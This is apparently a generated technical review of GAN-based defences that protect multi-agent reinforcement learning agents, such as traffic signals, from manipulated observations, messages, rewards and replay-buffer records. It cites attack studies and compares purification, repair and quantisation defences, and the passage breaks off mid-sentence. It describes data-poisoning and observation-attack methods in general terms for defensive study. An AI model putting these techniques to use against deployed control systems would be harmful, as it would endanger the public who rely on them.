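# GAN-based defences for multi-agent reinforcement learning against data manipulation

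## Learning agents, manipulated data and how a GAN works

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several decision-making programs, or agents, by trial and reward in a shared environment, such as a road network, a power grid or a formation of drones. The agents act on the data they receive, so someone can steer them by deliberately altering that data, which is called data manipulation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing with each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and the discriminator scores how real a sample looks. A GAN trained on enough ordinary data learns a statistical model of that data, which engineers can use to flag, repair or discard manipulated data.

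Few published systems combine a GAN, several learning agents and a deliberate attacker. Most have two of the three. For example, the GAN may protect a single agent, or it may fill in readings lost by a faulty sensor, with no attacker involved. How well these results apply to a system with all three depends on how the agents learn, where their data can be corrupted and what a GAN computes.

### Learning at four intersections

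Suppose a software agent controls the traffic signal at each of the four intersections at the corners of a city block. Every five seconds, each agent receives an observation, which consists of the number of vehicles waiting on each road into its intersection and the counts sent by its two neighbours. It then chooses an action, which is to give a green light to either the north–south road or the east–west road. Traffic moves, and all four agents receive the same reward, which is minus the total number of vehicles waiting at the four intersections, so shorter queues give a higher reward. A record of one such step (observation, action, reward, next observation) is called a transition.

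An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. Learning means adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods that Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, lay out, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ after observing $o$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

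$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $o'$ the next observation, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards and $\eta$ the size of the correction. Suppose the northwest agent currently rates "green for east–west" at −50. It takes that action, receives a reward of −10, and rates its best next action at −30. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this experience implies a value of −10 + 0.9 × (−30) = −37, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate rises from −50 to −48.7. Current systems use a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Many also store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it.

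Learning is harder for four agents than for one. While the northwest agent learns, its neighbours change their behaviour too, so the same action in the same traffic can bring different rewards from one day to the next. A single controller for all four signals would avoid this, but with two choices per signal, it would have to choose among 16 combinations at four intersections and more than a million at twenty. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach for cooperating agents.

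During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the full traffic state and the actions of all four agents. One common design has a central critic, a network that estimates the value $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_4)$ of the four actions taken together in state $s$. The critic's estimates guide the updates of four separate policies, each of the form $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a second family of methods, in which the algorithm learns one joint value for the team and factors it into a value for each agent. After training, the critic is discarded, and each signal runs on its own observation and whatever its neighbours send. This matters for security because, during training, one component has the data from all four intersections and could expose a count that disagrees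 with the others. After deployment, no component has all of that data unless someone adds one.

### Where an attacker can alter the data

Four points in this system are open to manipulation. The effect depends a good deal on whether the agents are still learning.

| What the attacker alters | At the four intersections | If the agents no longer learn | If the agents are still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
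| Observation | A camera's count drops from 12 to 2 | The signal keeps a full queue on red | The false count also enters the replay buffer |
| Message | The count that one signal sends its neighbour changes on the way | The neighbour prepares for traffic that never comes | The neighbour learns to misread its messages |
| Reward | The reported total of waiting vehicles is wrong | No effect | The agents come to prefer the wrong action |
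| Stored transition | An intruder edits the saved records | No effect | Every later sample from the buffer may carry the error |

False data injection is control engineers' term for feeding altered measurements to a controller. Poisoning is manipulation during training to make the agents learn a worse policy. In the calculation above, an attacker who changed the reward from −10 to −40 would move the estimate down to −51.7 instead of up to −48.7, making a sound action look slightly worse than before. One such change has little effect, but the algorithm may draw the same false transition from the replay buffer many times, and an attacker can plant more than one over time.

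The two phases overlap when agents keep learning in service. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences in MARL, warn that an adversary can poison such agents while they work by influencing the data they collect. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list a wider range of targets that includes the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Data filters cannot protect some of these. For example, an attacker who sends a convoy of real cars round the block in an odd pattern can disrupt traffic signals even though the vehicle counts are accurate.

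### Who is attacked, when, where and by how much

For the manipulation of observations there is a formal description, the observation-adversarial game of Standen and colleagues. They start from a standard model of several agents that each receive a partial observation and a reward, and add four items for every agent $i$:

- a tempo $\Theta_i$, which settles whether the agent comes under attack in a given state;
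- a scope $\Sigma_i$, the elements of the observation that the attacker changes;
- a magnitude $\Delta_i$, the most by which any one element may change;
- a function $v_i$, which produces the false values within those limits.

The observation that reaches agent $i$ is then

$$o'_i = \begin{cases} v_i\big(o_i, \Delta_i, \Sigma_i(s)\big) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha \\ o_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

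where $\alpha$ is a threshold. An attacker at the four intersections might leave three agents alone and attack the northeast one only in the evening rush, changing only the count of vehicles arriving from the west, by at most five. A true count of 12 could then become 7, but not 2. Since messages from other agents can form part of an observation, the same game covers altered messages. It does not cover altered rewards or edited records, because the survey deals only with attacks on agents in operation.

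The game extends a single-agent model from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In that model, the attacker changes the agent's observation but not the world itself. For example, a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position may hit a wall. The false observations must stay within a bounded set around the true one, since an attacker with no limits would make the problem trivial. Even within these bounds, the best ordinary policy can fail completely. In a three-state example that Zhang and colleagues constructed, the policy that was optimal without an attacker received no reward under attack, while a policy of random actions still received some.

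They also proved that the expected loss is at most a constant times the largest gap between the policy's action probabilities on a true observation and on any permitted false one. If a filter in front of the policy turns the true count of 12 and the false count of 7 into nearly the same input, the gap shrinks and so does the bound. But the policy then also has trouble telling a real 7 from a real 12.

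### What changes when there are several agents

A false input to one agent can affect others. If the northeast signal receives too low a count of traffic from the west, it holds that traffic on red, and the queue grows back towards the northwest intersection. The northwest agent then correctly observes a jam that the attacker caused and reacts, perhaps by sending more traffic south. The error thus spreads along the road as well as through the agents' messages. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues said they expected this kind of cascade and called for measurements of it.

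In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked agents in a simulated traffic game with four intersections and up to 20 vehicles. Each agent is a vehicle that can only stop or go and observes only what is near it. The attacker knew the whole system and altered messages to one vehicle at a time. When the vehicles shared their raw observations, the attacks raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to as many as 22. When the vehicles used a code of four messages that they had learned themselves, the average rose from 0.16 to at most 0.67. A team's vulnerability to attack evidently depends on what its agents share and how they share it.

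In the same experiments, how often an attack changed the victim's action did not reliably show how much harm it did. One rule for choosing when to attack changed the action on every attacked step, but collisions barely changed, staying at 0.17 or below. Another changed the action on 96 per cent of attacked steps and caused the 22 collisions. In a navigation game, some attacks even improved the team's performance. A defence that blocks a large share of manipulated inputs may therefore have blocked mostly harmless ones, so reward or collisions are the better measure.

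An attacker with full knowledge is a worst case. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) tested a much weaker one, who could read and alter the agents' observations but had no access to their policies, actions, rewards or training environment. The attacks were effective across 22 tasks in foraging, warehouse and combat games, and observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare them. In the foraging games, the largest alterations made teams take up to 285 per cent longer to finish. With the smallest alterations in that comparison, finishing times ranged from about 6 per cent shorter to 34 per cent longer. The agents had no defence in place, so these results do not measure how well any defence would work.

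Robustness to one kind of disturbance also does not guarantee robustness to another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, including traffic control and voltage control tasks built on real-world data. They disturbed either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly, and found that defences against the first could fail under the second. Researchers testing a GAN-based defence therefore have to state how many agents the attacker reached. It is worse still if an attacker takes full control of an agent that appears to keep working normally. Earlier work reviewed in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) found that a single such agent can severely degrade leading cooperative policies.

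Having several agents also helps the defender, because their observations are correlated. As Andam and colleagues point out, they encode information about the same environment. Suppose the northwest intersection counts 30 vehicles leaving towards the northeast one over two minutes, the northeast camera reports four arrivals, and there is no side road between them. One of the two counts is almost certainly wrong, although either might pass as normal by itself. A model that has learned how the four sets of counts usually fit together can detect the mismatch, which a model of one intersection cannot. However, this check cannot show which count is false. It is also weaker where agents have little of their surroundings in common, and an attacker who controls both cameras can make the false numbers agree.

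### The game between generator and discriminator

A GAN is one way to learn how such numbers usually fit together. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, until nobody can tell the forged notes from the real ones.

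Let $x$ be one sample, for example the vehicle counts at all four intersections at one moment. Real samples follow a distribution $p_{data}$. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and outputs a fake sample $G(z)$; its outputs follow a distribution $p_g$. The discriminator $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a sample is real. The two play

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x)\big)\big]$$

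Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}$ is the average over real samples and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}$ the average over the generator's outputs. The first term is large when $D$ gives real samples scores near 1, and the second is large when it gives fake samples scores near 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the total and $G$ to lower it. In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of real samples and a batch of random vectors and uses them to improve the discriminator a little. It then draws fresh random vectors and improves the generator a little. The two networks are hard to keep in balance, and training can be unstable.

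What would a perfect discriminator output? Hold the generator fixed and write $V$ as a single integral over all possible samples:

$$V = \int \big[\, p_{data}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\, dx$$

Assume that $D(x)$ can take any value at each $x$ separately, as an exercise on this question in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) tells its readers to imagine. A real network has a limited number of adjustable weights and cannot quite do this. Under the assumption, maximising the integral means maximising the bracket at every $x$. With $a = p_{data}(x)$, $b = p_g(x)$ and $y = D(x)$, the bracket is $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$. Its slope, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero when $a(1-y) = by$, that is, when $y = a/(a+b)$. The slope falls as $y$ grows, so this point is the maximum, and

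$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Some invented figures for the count on a single road show how the formula behaves.

| Vehicles waiting | Probability in real data | Probability from generator | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.95 |

The last row shows a problem for defenders. A queue of 60 is extremely rare, yet it scores higher than an everyday queue of 12 because the generator almost never produces it. The discriminator's score compares real data with the generator's data, so it does not directly measure how normal an observation is. The formula also does not include the attacker's data.

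Successful training makes this worse. With $D^*$ substituted into the objective, the generator minimises $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{data} \,\|\, p_g)$, where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. At the ideal end point, the generator therefore reproduces the real data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for everything, which makes it useless as a detector. The proof also leaves $D$ undefined wherever neither real nor generated samples occur, and a manipulated observation may well fall there. A trained network will still output a score for it, but the theory gives no reason to rely on that score.

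GANs may still work as a defence, because practical networks do not reach the ideal and their discriminators often keep some ability to separate normal data from odd data. Many designs also use the generator, measuring how closely it can reproduce a suspect observation. This measure stands in for the observation's probability, which a GAN cannot provide. As Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged, a GAN can produce samples but has no explicit formula for $p_g(x)$. Other designs change how the discriminator scores its input. In the Wasserstein GAN, a later variant, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score and is called a critic, which is unrelated to the critic in reinforcement learning.

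### Three defensive jobs

A GAN can detect manipulated data, repair them, or clean up training data by discarding or replacing what looks false. The more common defence is adversarial training, which exposes the agents to attacks while they learn. Standen and colleagues report that it tends to protect only against the attack used, and Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding attacked observations to the replay buffer made training unstable in most environments or did little against strong attacks. A GAN's advantage is that it can learn from normal data alone, so in principle it needs no examples of the attack, although an attacker who knows of the GAN can tailor the false data to it.

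A detector scores each observation and raises an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean observations that raise an alarm. If four intersections each produce a reading every five seconds, there are 2,880 readings an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about 29 false alarms an hour without any attack. An alarm also does not determine what the signal should do next. Its controller must still choose which traffic gets a green light, with one fewer observation to go on.

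If the system knows which values are missing, because a camera has failed or a detector has removed them, it can repair the observation by filling them in, which is called imputation. If it only suspects the observation as a whole, it can substitute a similar one that the generative model rates as normal, which is called purification. Purification is harder because the false values are mixed in with the true ones and all of them influence the result. It can also distort accurate data when there is no attack. After an accident, for example, it might change a real queue of 60 to a routine 25. Among the methods that alter inputs without first detecting an attack, Standen and colleagues found one that improved the agent's performance and one that reduced it. Repair does not require a GAN, and it can also be applied to messages between agents. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) reconstruct these messages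 to keep a team coordinated under attack, and report significantly better robustness.

A GAN can clean training data before a false transition affects a policy. A discriminator can score each transition as it enters or leaves the replay buffer, and the learning algorithm skips those that score badly. A generator can replace them with artificial transitions, so that the agents still have enough experience of the situations the attacker targeted. These defences require clean data to train the GAN. If the poisoning began before the GAN's training data were collected, the false records are part of $p_{data}$, and even a perfectly trained discriminator will score them as real.

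## Cleaning one agent's observations with a GAN

Purification with a GAN comes from image recognition, where a classifier may mislabel a picture after an attacker changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) puts a GAN in front of the classifier to remove such changes. The experiments had no learning agent, and a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. The method can still carry over to an agent, since a policy is also a network that turns an input into an output, and the GAN repairs the input before it reaches the policy.

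### Searching for the nearest normal observation

Defense-GAN trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and then uses only the generator, whose possible outputs $G(z)$ form a kind of catalogue of normal images. When an image $x$ arrives, the method looks for the random vector $z$ that gives the closest entry:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier receives $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. No formula gives $z^*$, so the method searches for it. Each search starts from a random $z$, calculates how the squared difference changes with each number in $z$, and moves $z$ slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, $L$. A search can get stuck at a $z$ that is better than those nearby but far from the best, so the method runs $R$ searches from different random starting points.

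For example, suppose the northern queue at an intersection is always twice as long as the eastern one, and a generator that takes a single random number $z$ has learned this as $G(z) = (10z, 5z)$. The true queues are 12 and 6, which corresponds to $z = 1.2$. An attacker lowers the northern count to 2, so the observation becomes (2, 6), and the search minimises $(10z-2)^2 + (5z-6)^2$. The slope of this expression is $250z - 100$. Starting from $z = 1$ with a step size of 0.002, the search moves to 0.7, then 0.55, then 0.475, and converges to 0.4. The repaired observation is therefore (4, 2).

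This pair of queues is normal, but it is only slightly closer to the truth than the manipulated pair. The northern count is still 8 too low, and the eastern count, which was correct, is now 4 too low. The search finds the normal observation nearest to the manipulated one, which may not be the true observation. If only the northern count were known to be suspect, imputation would do better, because it could hold the eastern count at 6 and recover the northern count of 12 exactly.

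The search also produces a warning signal, the squared difference left over at the end. In the example this difference is 20, while for the true observation it would be zero. Samangouei and colleagues propose raising an alarm whenever it exceeds a threshold. In their tests, the alarm worked well when the search used many steps and restarts, but very small changes were hard to detect while keeping the false-alarm rate low.

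### What the search costs

Each step of each restart requires one evaluation of the generator and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The main experiments use 10 restarts of 200 steps each, or 2,000 evaluations per observation. Ten agents that each repair their own observation need 20,000 evaluations every time they act.

The accuracy figures below are for a handwritten-digit classifier. The attacker had no access to this classifier and used a substitute to prepare changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

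| Steps | Restarts | Evaluations for one observation | Evaluations for ten agents | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 2,500 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

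For the same 2,000 evaluations, 20 short searches did better than 10 long ones. Adding searches also takes less time than lengthening them, because separate searches can run in parallel. Very long searches are counterproductive under attack, because with 1,600 steps the generator matches the manipulated image closely enough to reproduce some of the attacker's changes.

On one graphics card of the time, a search with 200 steps and 10 restarts took about 0.68 seconds. If traffic signals shared that card, searches for four of them would take 2.7 seconds, which fits into a five-second cycle, but searches for ten would take almost seven. The delay would be shorter with current hardware and a generator for a few dozen vehicle counts, which would be much smaller than one for images. It could still be too long for a drone that corrects its course every 20 milliseconds.

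The search protected the classifier better on some images than on others. In one test with digits, an attack cut accuracy from 99.7 to 14.1 per cent without the defence, but only to 98.9 per cent with it. On pictures of clothing, an attack cut accuracy from 93.5 to 51.3 per cent, and the defence raised that only to 58.6 per cent. Samangouei and colleagues used the same search settings for both, and note that the GAN and the settings need careful tuning, which is difficult without knowledge of the attack.

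With the defence in place, the same digit classifier scored 93.1 per cent against an attacker who had no access to it and 98.8 per cent against one who knew both the classifier and the defence. Readers should be cautious about the higher score. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can ignore it, so the second attack probably failed to exploit it. Doing so would have required tracing the effect of each pixel back through all 200 steps of the search. Other attacks do not need this tracing. *Generative Models for Security* (2021), a survey, points out that false images made by a generative model may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no separate perturbation to remove.

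### Repair in a single pass

A generator can also learn to do the repair itself. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, gave theirs the manipulated image as input instead of random numbers and trained it to output the clean original. Given a clean image $x$ and its manipulated copy $\tilde{x}$, the generator's loss is

$$\ell = \xi_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(x, G(\tilde{x})\big) + \xi_2\,\big[1 - \log D(G(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

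The first term is the mean squared pixel difference between the repaired image and the original. The second is large when the discriminator identifies the image as repaired, which pushes the generator towards images that look natural. The weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ balance the two terms. After training, each repair takes one evaluation, so ten agents need ten evaluations instead of 20,000.

In exchange, the training requires manipulated examples, whereas Defense-GAN's does not. Shen and colleagues made theirs with a simple attack that shifts every pixel at once. On handwritten digits, the repair cut the classifier's error rate under this attack from 96.3 to 2.8 per cent. Under a stronger attack that was not used in training, the error rate fell from 100 to 1.5 per cent. But when the attacker changed only the most influential pixels, 38.6 per cent of the answers were still wrong after repair.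 For the simple attack, raising the limit on the change per pixel from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the error rate after repair from 2.8 to 21 per cent.

Larger and more varied pictures were harder to repair. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, repair cut errors under the simple attack from 72.9 to 40.1 per cent. It raised errors on clean photographs slightly, from 22.9 to 24 per cent. In all these tests the attacker knew everything about the classifier but computed the changes against the classifier alone. The results therefore apply to an attacker who does not know that a repair network processes the pictures before they reach the classifier.

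### From single pictures to a series of decisions

An agent's mistakes affect what it observes next. If a repair hides a long queue, the signal keeps that queue on red and the queue grows. The next observation is then less like ordinary traffic, so a GAN trained on ordinary traffic may change it even more. However, the agent's earlier observations can help reveal manipulation. A queue that falls from 12 vehicles to 2 in five seconds on a red light is suspicious, even though both counts are normal.

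RL-VAEGAN is a GAN-based defence against manipulated observations, but it protects a single agent rather than a team. It treats manipulation as a change of style and translates a manipulated observation back into the style of clean ones while keeping its content, much as software can turn a photograph into a painting of the same scene. This suits fine noise spread over a game screen better than it suits a falsified vehicle count. An attacker who changes a count from 12 to 2 has changed the content, and the number has no style to translate back. Like APE-GAN, RL-VAEGAN also needs examples of manipulated observations for training.

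Other researchers have defended single agents without a GAN, and their experiments show more clearly how repair affects an agent's rewards. In an early example, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a network to predict a video game's next frame from its history. If the defence detected an attack, the agent acted on the predicted frame instead of the one it received. In tests on five Atari games, the method detected attacks better than the alternatives and earned higher rewards under attack.

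### Detecting first, then repairing

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly. Both autoencoders are recurrent, so their output also depends on earlier observations. The first acts as a detector. If any element of its rebuilt observation differs from the received one by more than a threshold, the second autoencoder supplies a repaired observation. Otherwise the agent gets the observation unchanged.

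To train the repair network, the researchers recorded clean observations and then ran attacks on the recordings rather than on a moving robot. Only two of their four attacks could be used this way, because the other two had to be trained against a moving robot, but they tested the defence against all four. The tests covered five simulated robots that hop, walk or run, each with policies from two learning algorithms.

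Without an attack, the defended agents kept between 91 and 100 per cent of their normal reward. The defence increased the reward under attack in every test, though by very different amounts. One attack cut a hopping robot's reward from about 3,500 to 267, and the defence raised it to 2,814. Another attack cut a four-legged robot's reward from 5,538 to −157, and the defence raised it to only 1,042. The defence gave a higher average reward under attack than a leading form of adversarial training in six of ten cases.

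Detecting manipulation before repairing observations limits the damage to clean data. The least accurate detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean observations, which would cause 144 unnecessary repairs an hour across the four intersections. Each repair replaces a true observation with an approximate one, which does much less harm than stopping the signal would.

Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about both networks and tried to fool the detector and the policy together. The defended agents' rewards ranged from 28 per cent lower to 63 per cent higher than under the earlier attacks. Even after the largest drop, the agent earned about four times as much as it had without a defence. Where rewards rose, the earlier attacks had done more damage, which suggests that the new ones were not the strongest possible.

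### Rounding instead of repairing

Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss under attack depends on how differently the policy acts on true and false observations. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to agents that transform their observations first. For policies that respond smoothly to their input, they showed that

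$$\text{largest loss of value} \le \zeta \, \max_{s}\, \max_{\tilde{s}} \, \|T_t(s) - T_d(\tilde{s})\|_2$$

where $s$ is the true observation, $\tilde{s}$ any false one that the attacker may substitute, $\zeta$ a constant, $T_t$ the transformation during training and $T_d$ the one in operation. There are two ways to make the right-hand side small. A repair network leaves observations alone during training ($T_t(s) = s$) and tries to bring $\tilde{s}$ back to $s$ in operation. Alternatively, the agent can round its observations in both phases, so that true and false ones often become identical.

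If a traffic signal rounds every vehicle count to the nearest ten, a true count of 12 and a false one of 7 both become 10, and the manipulation has no effect. Near a boundary, rounding can enlarge the manipulation: a true 14 becomes 10 and a false 16 becomes 20, so a change of two vehicles becomes a change of ten. Wider steps leave fewer boundaries but give the agent less information about the traffic. Luu and colleagues tested such rounding, which they call bit-depth reduction, and vector quantisation, which replaces a whole observation with the nearest entry from a list of typical ones. They compared both with two autoencoders that repair observations. The table shows rewards for the four-legged robot under the strongest of their five attacks, in which the attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn how to alter the observations.

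| Defence | No attack | Attacker knows the policy only | Attacker also knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,859 | −962 | −962 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 6,543 | 899 | 719 |
| Vector quantisation | 4,785 | 4,569 | 4,103 |
| Autoencoder | 6,002 | 1,384 | −154 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5,957 | 1,646 | −150 |

The autoencoders lost most of their benefit once the attacker knew about them. They are neural networks, so the attacker can calculate which changes will pass through them and mislead the policy. In a pole-balancing task, the variational autoencoder lowered the reward to 121, compared with 188 for no defence. In a reaching-arm task, however, both autoencoders remained clearly better than no defence. A GAN that repairs observations in one pass, such as APE-GAN, has the same weakness in principle, since its generator is also a neural network.

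Vector quantisation was much more robust, but it reduced the four-legged robot's reward by 30 per cent when there was no attack. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. It also roughly doubled the training time for this robot, from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps, and added 20 per cent to the running time, while an autoencoder added less than 2 per cent. The extra computation grows with the size of the observation, and Luu and colleagues did not test the method on images. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) notes that GANs and diffusion models also add computation, both in training and in use.

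### Several possible repairs and the worst case

All the repairs so far produce a single answer, and the policy treats it as the truth. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, kept the uncertainty instead. For agents that play video games from the screen, they used a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. It can create a new image from pure noise. To purify a frame, it starts from the frame the agent received, adds a little noise and then runs a limited number of cleaning steps. The process yields a set $M$ of possible true frames, and the agent chooses the action with the best result in the worst case:

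$$\pi(\tilde{o}) = \arg\max_a \min_{o \in M} Q(o,a)$$

Suppose a camera at an intersection reports 2 vehicles from the west, and the model gives both 2 and 12 as possible true counts. Green for east–west scores −40 if the true count is 2 and −35 if it is 12. Green for north–south scores −30 if the count is 2 and −60 if it is 12. An agent that trusted the camera would choose north–south. The cautious agent compares the worst cases, −40 and −60, and chooses east–west. This choice scores 10 points lower than north–south if the report is true and 25 points higher if the count is actually 12.

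Sun and Zheng also used this rule during training, so the policy learned under the same uncertainty it would face in operation. They report much better results than earlier defences under strong attacks and similar results under fairly weak ones. The number of cleaning steps does not have to match the size of the manipulation, because extra steps did not reduce performance in their tests. But the extra steps took time, and Sun and Zheng describe the standard diffusion model as less suitable for real-time decisions. A faster version compresses many cleaning steps into a few, which gives a different balance between speed and robustness.

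The method relies on the fact that small adversarial changes to individual pixels usually produce a frame that could never occur in the game, so the true frame is likely to be among the valid ones nearby. It does not help when an attacker shows the agent a valid but false frame, such as one with the ball in a different place. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to create attacks that change what a frame means, and these still reduce rewards. Attacks on traffic counts and other short lists of numbers normally produce valid but false observations. If an attacker changes a count from 12 to 7, the new count is still valid, and a model of a single intersection provides little basis for correcting it.

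### When two repairs contradict each other

The defences above protect one classifier or one agent. The simplest way to use them in a team is to give every agent its own copy, but the repaired observations can then be impossible in combination, even if each is plausible on its own.

For example, a 200-metre road might connect a northwest and a northeast intersection, with bus stops 50 and 150 metres from the northwest one. The agent at each intersection has a camera that reports a waiting bus's distance from the northwest intersection. In clean data, both cameras report 50 or both report 150, equally often. While a bus waits at 50, an attacker changes the northwest report to 90 and the northeast report to 105. Each agent's GAN moves its report to the nearest normal position, which is 50 for the northwest agent and 150 for the northeast one. The repair increases the gap between the reports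 from 15 metres to 100, although each repaired report is normal for its own camera.

If the signals give priority to buses, the northeast one may now stop its cross traffic for an eastbound bus that is still 150 metres away. If the policies share their observations, each also receives the pair (50, 150), which never occurred in training, so they may behave unpredictably. During training, a central critic would have the same problem and might pass its errors on to all the policies.

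This happens because each separate GAN learns only that its own camera reports 50 half the time and 150 half the time. Together, they treat all four combinations as equally likely, including the two contradictory ones. A single GAN trained on pairs of reports would learn that only (50, 50) and (150, 150) occur. For the received pair (90, 105), the squared distance to (50, 50) is $40^2 + 55^2 = 4{,}625$, and to (150, 150) it is $60^2 + 45^2 = 5{,}625$. The joint repair therefore gives 50 for both agents, which is correct.

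Joint repair guarantees agreement, but the agents can agree on the wrong answer:

| Reports received | Repaired separately | Repaired jointly | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 105 | 50 and 150 | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 120 | 50 and 150 | 150 and 150 | 50 |

In the second row, the attacker has pushed the northeast report 15 metres further. The distances are now 6,500 to (50, 50) and 4,500 to (150, 150), so the joint repair moves both agents to the wrong stop. The northwest agent would have found the right stop by itself. A third camera with an accurate report of 50 would change the distances to 6,500 and 14,500, and the joint repair would then choose the right stop. Joint repair becomes more reliable as more agents observe the same object, as long as the attacker cannot tamper with most of their reports.

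A joint search could also save computation. With 200 steps and 10 restarts, it evaluates one larger generator 2,000 times for the whole team, while ten agents searching separately evaluate a smaller one 20,000 times in total. However, a joint search needs all the agents' observations in one place, and they normally aren't collected that way after deployment. Every agent would have to wait for the slowest report, and an attacker could alter the reports on the way or attack the component that collects them. Neighbours could instead exchange several possible repairs each, like the candidates in Sun and Zheng's method, and keep only those that are consistent with each other. For this to work in the first row of the table, the northeast agent would need to offer 50 as its second choice.

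## Recovering lost and falsified readings in traffic signal control

A joint repair needs data from every intersection, which can be more than the links between traffic signals can carry. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *GAN and Multi-Agent DRL Based Decentralized Traffic Light Signal Control*, get round this limit by having neighbouring signals exchange only summary statistics and using a GAN to recover the rest of the traffic data. Their system has several learning agents but no attacker. RobustLight, a later multi-agent system, includes an attacker but restores the data with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. Since both systems supply a signal controller with readings it lacks, RobustLight's results give some idea of what a traffic GAN would face under attack.

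### A GAN that saves communication

Three of the same researchers had worked on an earlier version, *Global Traffic State Recovery Via Local Observations With Generative Adversarial Networks* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2020). They gave each intersection its own generator, which estimated the current traffic in the whole network from the traffic observed at that intersection. During training they also used a few statistics from the other intersections, which made the estimate more accurate. In the 2022 system, intersections still communicate during operation, but only with their neighbours.

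When a GAN reconstructs the full network state from local data, the discriminator usually receives the local data together with a real or generated state, so it can reject a state that looks realistic but does not match the local data. Sending summaries instead of raw counts can also greatly reduce communication. A signal that sends 12 lane counts to a neighbour every five seconds sends 144 numbers a minute, while an average and a measure of spread for the same minute are two numbers.

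The recovered state can miss unusual traffic elsewhere in the network. Suppose that on most days, when 12 vehicles wait at the northwest intersection, about three wait at the southeast one. An accident then leaves 40 waiting at the southeast intersection, but the queue has not yet reached any other intersection. A generator that has only the northwest data will still estimate about three there. Statistics from neighbouring intersections help once the queue starts to affect traffic at those intersections.

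Each signal also has to choose its own light in a way that serves the whole network. For this, Wang and colleagues use value decomposition, in which the learning algorithm fits a nonlinear function $f$ that links the values of the individual signals to the reward of the group:

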